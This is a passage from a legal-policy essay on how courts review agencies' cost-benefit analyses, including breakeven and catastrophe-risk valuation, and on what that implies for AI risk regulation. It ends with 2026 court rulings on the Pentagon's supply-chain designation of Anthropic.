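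The SEC cited *Prometheus*, under which an agency has no general duty to commission studies. Smith answered that the agency in *Prometheus* had received almost no data when it asked for some, whereas the SEC had ignored the data it received. An AI regulator that invites companies to submit estimates should therefore be ready to explain why it rejects any it does not accept.

The court also held that the SEC had not shown that buybacks for improper reasons were a real problem. The SEC argued that investors were uncertain about companies' motives even if bad motives were rare. Smith replied that the importance of this uncertainty depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm. Under his reasoning, an AI agency could act on a small chance of an enormous harm, but it would have to describe both the chance and the harm.

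The court was arguably too demanding on this point. The SEC wanted companies to state their reasons partly because outsiders did not know them, which resembles the catch-22 that Sentelle had rejected. But the British study weakens this defense of the SEC, because it suggested a way to estimate, without the rule, how many buybacks were suspicious.

The SEC had also contradicted itself. It counted the new disclosures as a benefit because they would give investors valuable information that companies were keeping from competitors, but it concluded that most companies would lose little by disclosing that information. Smith thought the SEC could not treat the information as valuable when counting benefits and nearly worthless when counting costs.

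The Fifth Circuit gave the SEC 30 days to correct the rule and refused its request for more time. After the SEC missed the deadline, the court vacated the rule in December 2023.

### Two rules adopted at one meeting

In *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (2025), the Fifth Circuit extended this scrutiny to the combined effect of related rules. In October 2023 the SEC adopted a rule on reporting loans of shares and, about 75 minutes later at the same meeting, one on reporting short sales. The two activities are closely connected because a short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.

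An agency measures a rule's effects against a baseline, the world without the rule. The SEC included the lending rule in the baseline for the short sale rule. It did not consider the short sale rule when it analyzed the lending rule, reasoning that the short sale rule was still a proposal. Judge Cory Wilson called this "a short-cutting fiction" because the SEC plainly intended to adopt both. He rejected the SEC's argument that considering each rule's effect on the other would double-count effects, since the rules applied to different groups and could affect them differently.

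The court rejected most of the challengers' other arguments, including a claim that the two rules contradicted each other. It sent both rules back to the SEC without vacating them, as Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Remands SEC's Securities Lending and Short Position Reporting Rules* (2025) reports. Wilson wrote that the SEC had failed to "consider and quantify" the rules' combined effect. The word "quantify" is hard to reconcile with the court's statement two years earlier that the SEC has no general duty to quantify.

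The decision matters for an agency that regulates AI in several steps. Suppose one rule requires tests before a model's release and another requires an outside audit, and each on its own would delay the release by two months. Together they might still delay it by two months if auditors can work during the tests, but the delay would be four months if auditors have to wait for the results. An agency that analyzed each rule separately would not find out how long the combined delay would be.

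### When a voluntary analysis can sink a rule

Statutes required the SEC and the CFTC to consider economic effects. But a court can also strike down a rule over a flawed cost-benefit analysis that no statute required. The D.C. Circuit said in a 2012 case brought by home builders that when an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis, a "serious flaw" in it can make the rule unreasonable. The Fifth Circuit repeated this principle in the buyback case.

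The principle follows from *Chenery* and *State Farm*. If an agency's stated reason is that benefits exceed costs, and the figures do not support that claim, the agency cannot defend itself in court by arguing that it could have given a different reason.

A court is more likely to treat a flaw as serious if correcting it could change the agency's decision. Suppose an AI agency justifies a rule by estimating benefits of $900 million a year and costs of $400 million. If it overlooked $50 million in staff costs, the benefits would still be twice the costs. If it overlooked $600 million in costs from delayed products, the costs would exceed the benefits, and a court would probably send the rule back. The agency can protect itself by testing its main assumptions and reporting how far each could change before it would decide differently.

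Courts may not set a rule aside for a harmless error, but they differ in how readily they consider an error harmless. The Fifth Circuit does so only if the error "clearly had no bearing" on the agency's procedure or decision. In the buyback case, the SEC's unproven concern about improper motives affected almost every part of its explanation, so its argument about better share prices could not have saved the rule even if the court had accepted it.

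An agency might try to avoid the problem by publishing a cost-benefit analysis and stating that the rule does not rely on it, as the EPA did in its mercury finding. If the statute allows the agency to decide on safety alone, the disclaimer may protect the rule from errors in the analysis. But the agency then can't use the analysis to defend the rule.

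## Valuing protection against a catastrophe of unknown probability

An agency that wants to prevent a catastrophe usually knows roughly what its rule would cost but has little idea what the benefits would be worth. The D.C. Circuit has said that agencies need not "measure the immeasurable". However, a different appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule because the agency had left an uncertain benefit out of its cost-benefit analysis.

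Estimating the chance of a catastrophe is difficult partly because there are few past cases. After the BP oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department tightened its safety rules for deepwater wells. As the law professors Masur and Posner recount in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), one of the 4,123 such wells already drilled had caused a catastrophic spill, so the Department put the chance at 1 in 4,123 for each new well. A year earlier, the same method would have given a chance of zero. BP's costs had reached $42.2 billion by early 2013, which at those odds would make the expected loss about $10 million per well. But the Department did not estimate how much its safety measures would lower the chance of a spill, so this figure doesn't show what the measures were worth.

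Experts can fill such gaps with judgment, but their estimates may differ by factors of ten or more. If three experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, the average is about 1 in 3,000, and the first expert's estimate accounts for 99 percent of it. A rare worst case can likewise account for nearly all of the average harm. If 99 out of 100 disasters of some type would kill 100 people and the other one would kill 1 million, the average is about 10,100 deaths.

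### The breakeven calculation

The expected benefit of a rule against a catastrophe is the amount by which it lowers the probability, multiplied by the loss:

*expected benefit per year = reduction in yearly probability × loss*

The rule is worth its cost if this benefit is at least as large as the yearly cost. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the smallest reduction that would justify the rule:

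*breakeven reduction = yearly cost ÷ loss*

A rule that costs $200 million a year and guards against a loss of $1 trillion breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by 1 in 5,000. The agency then has to judge whether the rule is likely to do that much. It may be able to judge this without knowing the exact probability, but it needs some idea of the existing risk, because a rule cannot remove more risk than there is. If the catastrophe has only a 1 in 10,000 chance each year without the rule, the rule would cost more than it is worth even if it worked perfectly.

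After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government used breakeven analysis for a rule requiring travelers, including Americans, to show a passport or another approved document when arriving by land or sea from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. The Departments of Homeland Security and State expected the rule to cost $3.3 billion from 2005 to 2018, and said they could not readily quantify its security benefits by the usual methods.

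*Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Willis and LaTourrette 2008) calculates the breakeven point for the land border rule. It uses a commercial model of terrorism risk to estimate that attacks would cost the United States an average of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value placed on deaths and injuries. To justify its cost of roughly $350 million a year, the rule would have to prevent 7 to 13 percent of those losses. That share rises to 14 to 26 percent if the true risk is half the model's estimate, and falls to about 3.5 to 6.6 percent if it is double.

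These figures narrow the dispute, but they do not show whether checking passports would prevent 10 percent of terrorist losses or none. A group that could not get its members through a checkpoint might recruit people already in the country. Defenders of the rule would still need evidence of how attackers cross borders and how often better documents would stop them.

Airport body scanners raised the same problem. After a court ordered the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take public comments on them, the Mercatus Center, a research center that often criticizes regulation, complained that the agency's proposal lacked even a breakeven analysis. The TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) finalized the rule. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the final analysis estimated the cost at $2.1 billion for 2008 to 2017 and included a table of how often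 the scanners would have to avert an attack to break even. At about $215 million a year, the scanners would break even if they stopped a $5 billion attack roughly once every 23 years.

Harper, Mueller and Stewart argued in comments for the Cato Institute that the scanners were not cost-effective and might not stop attacks. They also warned that some passengers would drive instead of flying, and driving is more dangerous. An agency should add the resulting road deaths to the cost before it calculates the breakeven point, much as the Fifth Circuit expected the EPA to weigh the dangers of asbestos substitutes.

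### How courts treat benefits that are hard to price

The Ninth Circuit's *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008) concerned fuel economy standards for pickup trucks, vans and SUVs. To set the standards for 2011 models, NHTSA hypothetically added fuel-saving technology to manufacturers' planned vehicles until the next improvement would have cost as much as it was worth. Any benefit the agency left out therefore lowered the standard. NHTSA left out the value of emitting less carbon dioxide, saying that published estimates varied too widely.

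The court held that this was arbitrary and capricious. Estimates varied, but the value was "certainly not zero", and the government's lawyer conceded that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon. NHTSA argued that it had assigned no value rather than a value of zero, but the judges saw no difference because the benefit appeared nowhere in the analysis. The agency had put dollar values on other uncertain effects, including noise, congestion and energy security.

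The omission could have changed the result. Several commenters and a National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended a value of $50 per ton of carbon, or about 15 cents per gallon of gasoline saved. One group calculated that using this value would raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon. NHTSA's standards rose by only 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011. The court told the agency to put a dollar value on the carbon savings and reconsider the standards.

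Eight years later, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld an agency's use of an uncertain value in *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy* (2016). The Department had set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators and calculated their climate benefits using the "social cost of carbon", a government estimate of the damage done by each additional ton of emissions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody had disclosed who had produced the estimate, that the inputs lacked peer review, and that the formulas linking warming to damage were arbitrary.

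The Department acknowledged that the estimates had limitations and cited a 2010 report by the agencies involved and comments supporting the estimates, but it did not answer these three points one by one. The court thought this was enough. It also let the Department compare worldwide climate benefits with national costs, because American emissions affect the whole world's climate and the challengers had not identified any foreign costs that the Department had missed.

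The Fifth Circuit was much less forgiving in the share buyback case, where the SEC had ignored suggestions for measuring its rule's effects. The Department of Energy may have benefited from having a strong case even without counting the benefits of lower carbon emissions. It expected its standards to bring consumers a net gain of at least $4.93 billion and to cost manufacturers at most $165 million, so a lower carbon value would probably not have changed its decision.

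Neither decision settles how an agency should value protection against a catastrophe. Both concerned the dollar value of a harm that each ton of emissions was expected to increase. An agency can value the deaths from a catastrophe in the usual way, but it may have no good evidence of how much its rule would lower the probability of the catastrophe.

*Center for Biological Diversity* would still help a challenger who argued that an agency had undervalued safety. If commenters submit credible estimates and all of them show some reduction in risk, an agency that leaves the benefit out has in effect valued it at zero. The argument is weaker if some credible experts think the rule would achieve nothing. In a 1992 case, the Ninth Circuit had let the EPA disregard the benefits of recycling. The court distinguished that case because the challengers in it had no hard evidence that recycling would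 reduce an incinerator's pollution.

*Zero Zone* suggests that an agency can use a disputed estimate if it acknowledges the estimate's weaknesses and explains why it is still useful. The case does not show that a court would accept a rough guess as the main justification for an expensive rule.

### Guessing, breaking even and guarding against the worst

Masur and Posner want agencies to guess at the costs and benefits they now leave unquantified. They studied 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013 and found that agencies had fully quantified both costs and benefits for only two. For 56, agencies had put no number at all on the costs, the benefits or both. The practice has continued. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a White House report which found that agencies did not quantify either costs or benefits for 36.7 percent of 30 major rules reviewed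 in fiscal 2023.

In one of Masur and Posner's examples, a factory exposes 100 workers to a chemical that causes cancer in rats but whose effects on people nobody has studied. Masks would cost $1 million. An experienced official thinks each worker has a 1 percent chance of dying from the chemical, which implies one expected death, and that half of them will get headaches. At $6 million per life, plus a small sum for the headaches, the masks are worth $6.01 million. An economist who valued them at zero for lack of proof would also be guessing, and the guess would be worse because it ignores the evidence from rats and the official's experience.

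They would make the agency publish its guess, label it as a guess, and revise it as evidence arrives. They recognize that officials could pick numbers to justify rules they already wanted, but answer that publishing a number exposes the official to correction and lets White House reviewers compare the values different agencies use for the same harm.

Sunstein is less demanding. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he recommended breakeven analysis for agencies that know too little to estimate benefits directly. In his example, if a $200 million clean water rule would clean up 20 small lakes or rivers that few people use, each would have to be worth $10 million to justify the cost, which seems unlikely. If it would clean up 200,000 that people use often, each would need to be worth only $1,000. In both cases the agency can decide without a precise figure. Upper and lower bounds also help,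 because a rule is clearly worthwhile if even the lowest plausible benefit exceeds its cost.

Masur and Posner call the breakeven calculation "idle" because an official who decides that $1,000 per lake is plausible must have some estimate of what a clean lake is worth. They think the official should publish that estimate. They are right that the decision depends on one. But sometimes the agency only needs to know that a clean lake is worth more than $1,000, and that is easier to defend in court than a specific figure such as $4,300.

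In *Breaking Bad*, Farber (2014) doubts that agencies are good at setting the bounds. Officials failed to foresee that terrorists would use passenger jets as weapons or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. He also warns against asking only whether the benefit is more likely than not to exceed the breakeven point. A rule that costs $200 million and has a 95 percent chance of preventing $50 million in harm and a 5 percent chance of preventing $10 billion will probably prevent less harm than it costs, but its expected benefit is about $548 million.

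In his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein considered the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. He thinks the rule is usually a mistake when an agency can estimate probabilities, because the agency would spend heavily on very unlikely dangers. But he thinks it can be reasonable when the agency cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding that outcome does not cost too much.

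Other critics distrust all these methods. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2015 that analyses of financial rules are "guesstimated", and that judicial review would do more to hide an agency's discretionary choices than to discipline them. For catastrophes, critics worry that an official can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster.

### When the loss is human extinction

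How justified this worry is depends on the size of the loss. The table below shows how much a rule would have to lower the yearly probability of a disaster to break even, with each life valued at $10 million.

| Yearly cost of the rule | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | Extinction (8 billion deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 million |
| $10 billion | Only if the disaster was otherwise certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
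| $1 trillion | Impossible | 1 in 10 | 1 in 80,000 |

The calculation rules out expensive measures against a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, but almost none against extinction. Few people could confidently rule out that a trillion-dollar program would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 80,000, or that it would raise the risk by as much, perhaps by moving dangerous work to countries with weaker rules. Counting only the roughly 340 million Americans would make the reduction needed to justify a program about 24 times larger, but still too small to judge with confidence. Counting future generations would make the needed reduction even smaller and harder to judge.

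The $10 million figure is also unreliable at this scale, because economists derive such values from small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Multiplying $10 million by 8 billion people gives $80 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year and more than humanity could pay.

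Masur and Posner's method has a different problem, because an agency gets almost no chance to correct its guess. Suppose the agency thinks the yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. After ten years without a catastrophe, it should lower its confidence in the higher figure only from 50 percent to 49.8 percent. It might learn more from near misses and laboratory tests, but only if it has a good theory of how they relate to extinction.

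An agency can apply maximin without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but the rule doesn't clearly favor either choice if extinction is the worst outcome of both regulating and not regulating. A strict limit on AI might prevent one route to extinction but delay a defense against another, such as an engineered disease. Sunstein's condition that the protection not cost too much is sensible, but the agency must still decide what cost is too high.

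The critics are therefore largely right about extinction, but not about smaller catastrophes. An agency would do better to show that its rule is worthwhile based on a loss it can describe, such as an attack that kills 10,000 people, and mention extinction as an additional reason. It would still need evidence that the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe at all, because multiplying by a larger loss doesn't show that the rule has any effect.

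### The current federal guidance

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues Circular A-4, which guides agencies in analyzing costs and benefits. The version now in force dates from 2003. It directs agencies to put a dollar value on effects where they can, and to formally analyze the uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year. If important benefits remain unquantified, the agency should ask how small they could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. Masur and Posner object that OMB does not say what to do with the answer, beyond using professional judgment.

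OMB revised the circular in 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Febrizio, Hay and Xie, traces the changes between the April draft and the November final version. The revision replaced the standard discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a single rate of 2 percent, and used lower rates for the distant future. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

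The choice of discount rate matters most for distant dangers. A $1 trillion loss 50 years from now counts as $372 billion today at 2 percent, $228 billion at 3 percent and $34 billion at 7 percent. To justify the same cost, a rule would have to reduce the probability of that loss by 11 times as much at 7 percent as at 2 percent. If the loss is five years away, it counts as $906 billion at 2 percent and $713 billion at 7 percent, so the withdrawal makes less difference to an agency that fears a catastrophe soon. The 2003 version also lets agencies test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on future generations.

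Economists still disagree about how much of the revision was worth keeping. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) supports updating the guidance, with some reservations. Cordes was one of eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB.

Until February 2025, independent commissions such as the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not have to submit their rules to the White House for approval. An executive order then ended that exemption, and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) gave agencies until April 21 to comply fully. Making an AI regulator independent would therefore no longer exempt it from this review.

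Companies generally cannot sue an agency just for violating the executive orders behind Circular A-4, but they can use the circular to argue that an analysis was unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit cited the 2003 version in the fuel economy case, noting its instruction that agencies monetize costs and benefits whenever possible.

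## Completing the record before the decision

An agency can estimate a risk well, choose a sensible limit and weigh the costs, and still lose in court because it completed the record too late. Under *Chenery*, evidence and arguments offered after the decision seldom help. Before it signs the rule, the agency must publish the evidence it relies on, consider the obvious alternatives, answer the important comments and write down its real reasons.

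### Publishing the evidence

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give notice and a chance to comment, but it does not expressly require them to publish their data. In the 1970s, appeals courts reasoned that people cannot comment usefully on evidence they have not seen.

In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), the federal appeals court in New York applied this reasoning to a numeric safety limit. To prevent botulism, the Food and Drug Administration required companies that smoke fish to heat it to 180 degrees Fahrenheit for 30 minutes, or to a lower temperature if they used more salt. The agency did not disclose the scientific studies behind these figures during the comment period, so companies could not criticize them. It also never answered a complaint that the treatment would make whitefish unsaleable. The court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish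 processor.

The D.C. Circuit held in 2008 that an agency cannot rely on part of a study and hide the rest. The FCC had released its staff's studies of radio interference from power lines with some passages blacked out, and the court ordered it to release those passages. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote separately that the duty to disclose has little basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act and is hard to reconcile with *Vermont Yankee*. He is now on the Supreme Court, which might one day narrow the duty, but an agency would be unwise to count on that.

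For an AI risk limit, the agency should publish its formula as well as its data. A commenter who thinks attackers will make 500 attempts a year instead of 50 should be able to change that figure and see how the estimate changes.

### Considering the obvious alternatives

*State Farm* requires an agency to consider alternatives that are already part of the policy it is changing. The Supreme Court applied this rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The DACA program had given people brought to the country illegally as children both protection from deportation and access to work permits and other benefits. The Attorney General concluded that the program was unlawful, for reasons that mainly concerned the benefits. The Department then ended the whole program without discussing whether to keep only the protection from deportation. The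 Court ruled against the Department by five votes to four.

Nine months after the original decision, a new Secretary wrote a memo with further reasons for ending the program. The Court did not rely on the new reasons, because the Secretary had defended the old decision instead of making a new one. So an agency that finds a gap in its reasoning should reopen the question and decide again, even if it expects to reach the same result.

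An AI agency's evidence determines which alternatives are obvious. If all the agency's examples of misuse involve models open to the public, it should explain why its limit also covers models that only a developer's own staff can use. If its tests show that screening customers works nearly as well as delaying a release, it should explain why it chose delay.

### The comment the EPA did not answer

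An agency does not have to answer every comment, but *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how a single unanswered point can stop a large rule. The Clean Air Act requires states to control pollution that contributes significantly to a neighboring state's failure to meet air quality standards. The EPA concluded that 23 states had not submitted adequate plans for ozone, so in 2023 it wrote one plan for all of them. It chose the required controls by looking for the point where further spending would improve downwind air only slightly.

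Commenters warned that some states might drop out of the plan, and that the EPA would then need a new analysis. Courts later blocked the EPA's rejection of 12 states' own plans. Those states accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions the EPA had expected to address.

The EPA said in its final rule that the rule would still apply to the remaining states if others left, but it did not explain why the same controls would still make sense for them. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the rule while the D.C. Circuit considered the challenge. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that there might be a good explanation, but that the EPA had not given one in the rule. The Court decided only that the challengers would probably win, but companies did not have to comply in the meantime.

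Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the explanation was already in the record. The EPA had based its cost limits on national data about each industry, not on the number of states in the plan. If a device costs $5,000 for each ton of pollution it removes, it costs that much whether the plan covers 23 states or 11. She also doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough for the EPA to notice it. Her account of the method is persuasive, which makes the case more worrying for agencies, because the EPA might have avoided the stay by explaining the method in a paragraph of the final rule.

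An AI agency could receive a similar comment. Suppose its rule covers six developers, and a commenter points out that two may win exemptions in court. If attackers could switch to those two companies' models, safeguards at the other four might achieve little. The agency should either show that the rule is still worth its cost with four developers or say at what point it would reconsider.

### A stated reason that was not the real one

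In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office. His staff first looked for another agency to request it, and the Justice Department made its request only after Ross had approached the Attorney General.

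In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts and four colleagues held that the evidence could support Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, even though the Census Bureau had recommended collecting the data another way. Roberts and the other four justices held that Ross's explanation was unacceptable because it appeared "contrived". Agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions", since judicial review is pointless if the court is examining an invented reason. The administration then dropped the citizenship question.

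The decision allows officials to favor a policy before they study it and to have political motives alongside their stated ones. Courts rarely question whether an agency's stated reason is its real one, and they need strong evidence of bad faith to do so. But if an AI agency justified a limit as protection against biological attacks, and its emails showed that it had picked the number to keep one company's model off the market, a court could well reject the limit however good the evidence about biological attacks was.

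### Two rulings on the Pentagon and Anthropic

The government withdrew the Fable 5 export order before any court ruled on it, but an earlier dispute with Anthropic led to two judgments. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also threatened to use a different law to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude.

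Anthropic refused, and on Friday, February 27, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to make the designation. He signed the formal determination the following Tuesday, relying on two statutes with separate routes to court. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reviewed the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reviewed the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which only that court may review.

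| Issue | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a supply-chain risk | Inadequate | Ample |
| Less intrusive measures | The Pentagon asserted that none was available but did not discuss any | The Pentagon could reasonably prefer a clean break |
| No hearing before the decision | Violated due process | Lawful, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
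| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, two to one |

Neither case involved a numeric threshold. The Pentagon called the risk unacceptable without estimating its probability, and it was choosing suppliers, not writing a rule for an industry. The rulings are still useful because the two courts reached opposite results on the same events and largely the same four-page memo.

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. In California, Judge Rita Lin read this as a law against covert acts, so the Pentagon needed some reason to think Anthropic would secretly tamper with Claude. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that this requires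 no bad motive. Under that reading, Anthropic's openly stated restrictions could count as the risk, and the company admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented solely on the statute's meaning, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. She argued that "manipulate" must refer to deceptive, subversive acts because it follows words such as "sabotage". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her view that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

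Henderson's reading fits the law's apparent purpose better, but the majority's has some support in the text. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and a company can "extract data" without malice. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, so both courts could be right about whether Anthropic met the definition each applied.

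Lin also found that the Pentagon had reached its decision through a flawed process. Under Secretary Emil Michael's memo was dated Monday, March 2, after Hegseth had announced the result. The only earlier document the government offered in support was a contractor's preliminary report from February 26, which contained no evidence of the supposed risks. The others were dated March 2 or 3 or came from the lawsuit. The government cited an immigration case in which an official had also favored a result in advance, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

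The Pentagon's reasons also changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. In his second declaration, a week after the first, Michael discussed only the danger from future updates. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and Lin found nothing in the record explaining why those tests would fail.

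Lin also considered an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the determination, saying the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The email was hard to reconcile with his memo, which called the company hostile and an unacceptable threat. She cited *Department of Commerce* and concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

The record contained only statements that no less intrusive measure was available. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees did not discuss any such measures, although the statute required them to. One obvious option was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. The Pentagon's regulations also required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but it used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

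The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to evidence that Claude might not work when needed. Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Lin had discounted both concerns. One set of refusals had occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the military operation. On remote access, Katsas noted that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber".

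Katsas wrote that judges owe "more deference" to the Pentagon's assessments of national security, according to CCIA. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". At the oral argument in May, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, seemed reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon, while Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

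Lin agreed that the government deserved deference on national security, but she thought that even the greatest deference could not help an agency that had given no reason to expect sabotage. Deference also could not settle what "manipulate" means, because after *Loper Bright* courts decide for themselves what statutes mean.

Deference probably mattered most to the finding on less intrusive measures, because both statutes require that finding in nearly the same words. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. That reason is sensible, but Lin had found no discussion of alternatives in the documents before her, so under *Chenery* it matters whether Hegseth gave it himself, perhaps when he refused to reconsider in June.

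The D.C. Circuit was also more forgiving about timing. The Pentagon sent Anthropic the materials supporting its determination on March 19, more than two weeks after making it. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3. The majority held that any mistake in skipping advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and failed. This seems too generous, because Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" in February. His refusal to change it in June is weak evidence that he would have ignored the same arguments before committing himself.

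A civilian agency setting an AI risk limit should not expect the same treatment, because it would have months to prepare and a court would have less reason to accept a hearing after the fact. If the agency announced a limit of 1 in 100,000 on a Friday and its staff wrote the risk assessment over the weekend, its position would resemble the Pentagon's in California.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. Lin's judgment also rested on her holdings that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic's speech and the Fifth by denying it due process. Even if a higher court disagreed with her about the record, it would still have to consider those holdings. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) notes that the government had earlier gone to the Ninth Circuit to appeal her preliminary order blocking the designation.

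On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

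### Using evidence that the agency cannot publish

Much of the best evidence about AI risk is secret. Developers treat their test results as confidential, and intelligence agencies classify what they know about potential attackers. Outsiders can't check an agency's risk limit if the agency publishes none of this evidence, but publishing all of it might help an attacker, and a federal criminal law bars officials from revealing trade secrets without legal authority.

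The agency can usually publish the figures that affect its conclusion and withhold the dangerous details. For example, suppose developers report that testers got past their models' safeguards in 40 of 2,000 attempts, or 2 percent. The agency uses this rate to calculate that the yearly chance of a mass attack is 4 in a million, below its limit of 10 in a million. It can publish the number of attempts, the testers' level of skill and the definition of success without publishing any harmful prompts.

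The regulator should also publish the range of failure rates across models. If the worst model failed in 6 percent of attempts and risk rises in proportion to the failure rate, its estimated risk is 12 in a million, which is over the limit. Commenters who saw only the average would not know to ask about that model.

Combining companies' figures does not always keep them confidential. If only two developers report results, each can subtract its own from the total and learn the other's. The agency may then need to let a limited group see the underlying data. In rulemakings on the prices of business data lines, the FCC let outside lawyers and experts examine companies' confidential data after they signed an order that barred them from sharing it. An AI agency could let independent security researchers see test results on similar terms. The researchers would file a public version of their comments,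 and the court would receive the full version under seal.

The California ruling describes a useful minimum procedure for when some evidence is classified. Lin relied on D.C. Circuit cases about groups the government had listed as terrorist organizations or Chinese military companies. Those cases require the government to notify the organization, disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely on, and allow a written reply before acting, unless it can show a specific need for urgency. They are due process cases about particular organizations, so they do not directly govern an industry-wide rule, but they show that having some secret evidence does not excuse an agency from disclosing the rest. The Pentagon's excuse was especially weak because it later filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

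Judges can read classified evidence in private, which protects the secret, but the judge then hears only the government's account of the evidence, and no opposing expert can point out a mistake. An agency should therefore say how much its decision depends on the classified evidence. If public evidence puts the yearly risk at 3 in 100,000 and classified evidence raises the estimate to 5, the agency can say that it would adopt a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the public evidence alone. If the public estimate is only 0.5 in 100,000, the case for acting depends on material that commenters cannot see.

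In that situation, the agency could ask outside experts with security clearances to review the classified evidence and publish their conclusions, including any disagreements. The agency should at least publish the limit itself, unlike the White House, whose testing framework reportedly has a classified threshold.

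## How consistent judicial review is and what a loss costs

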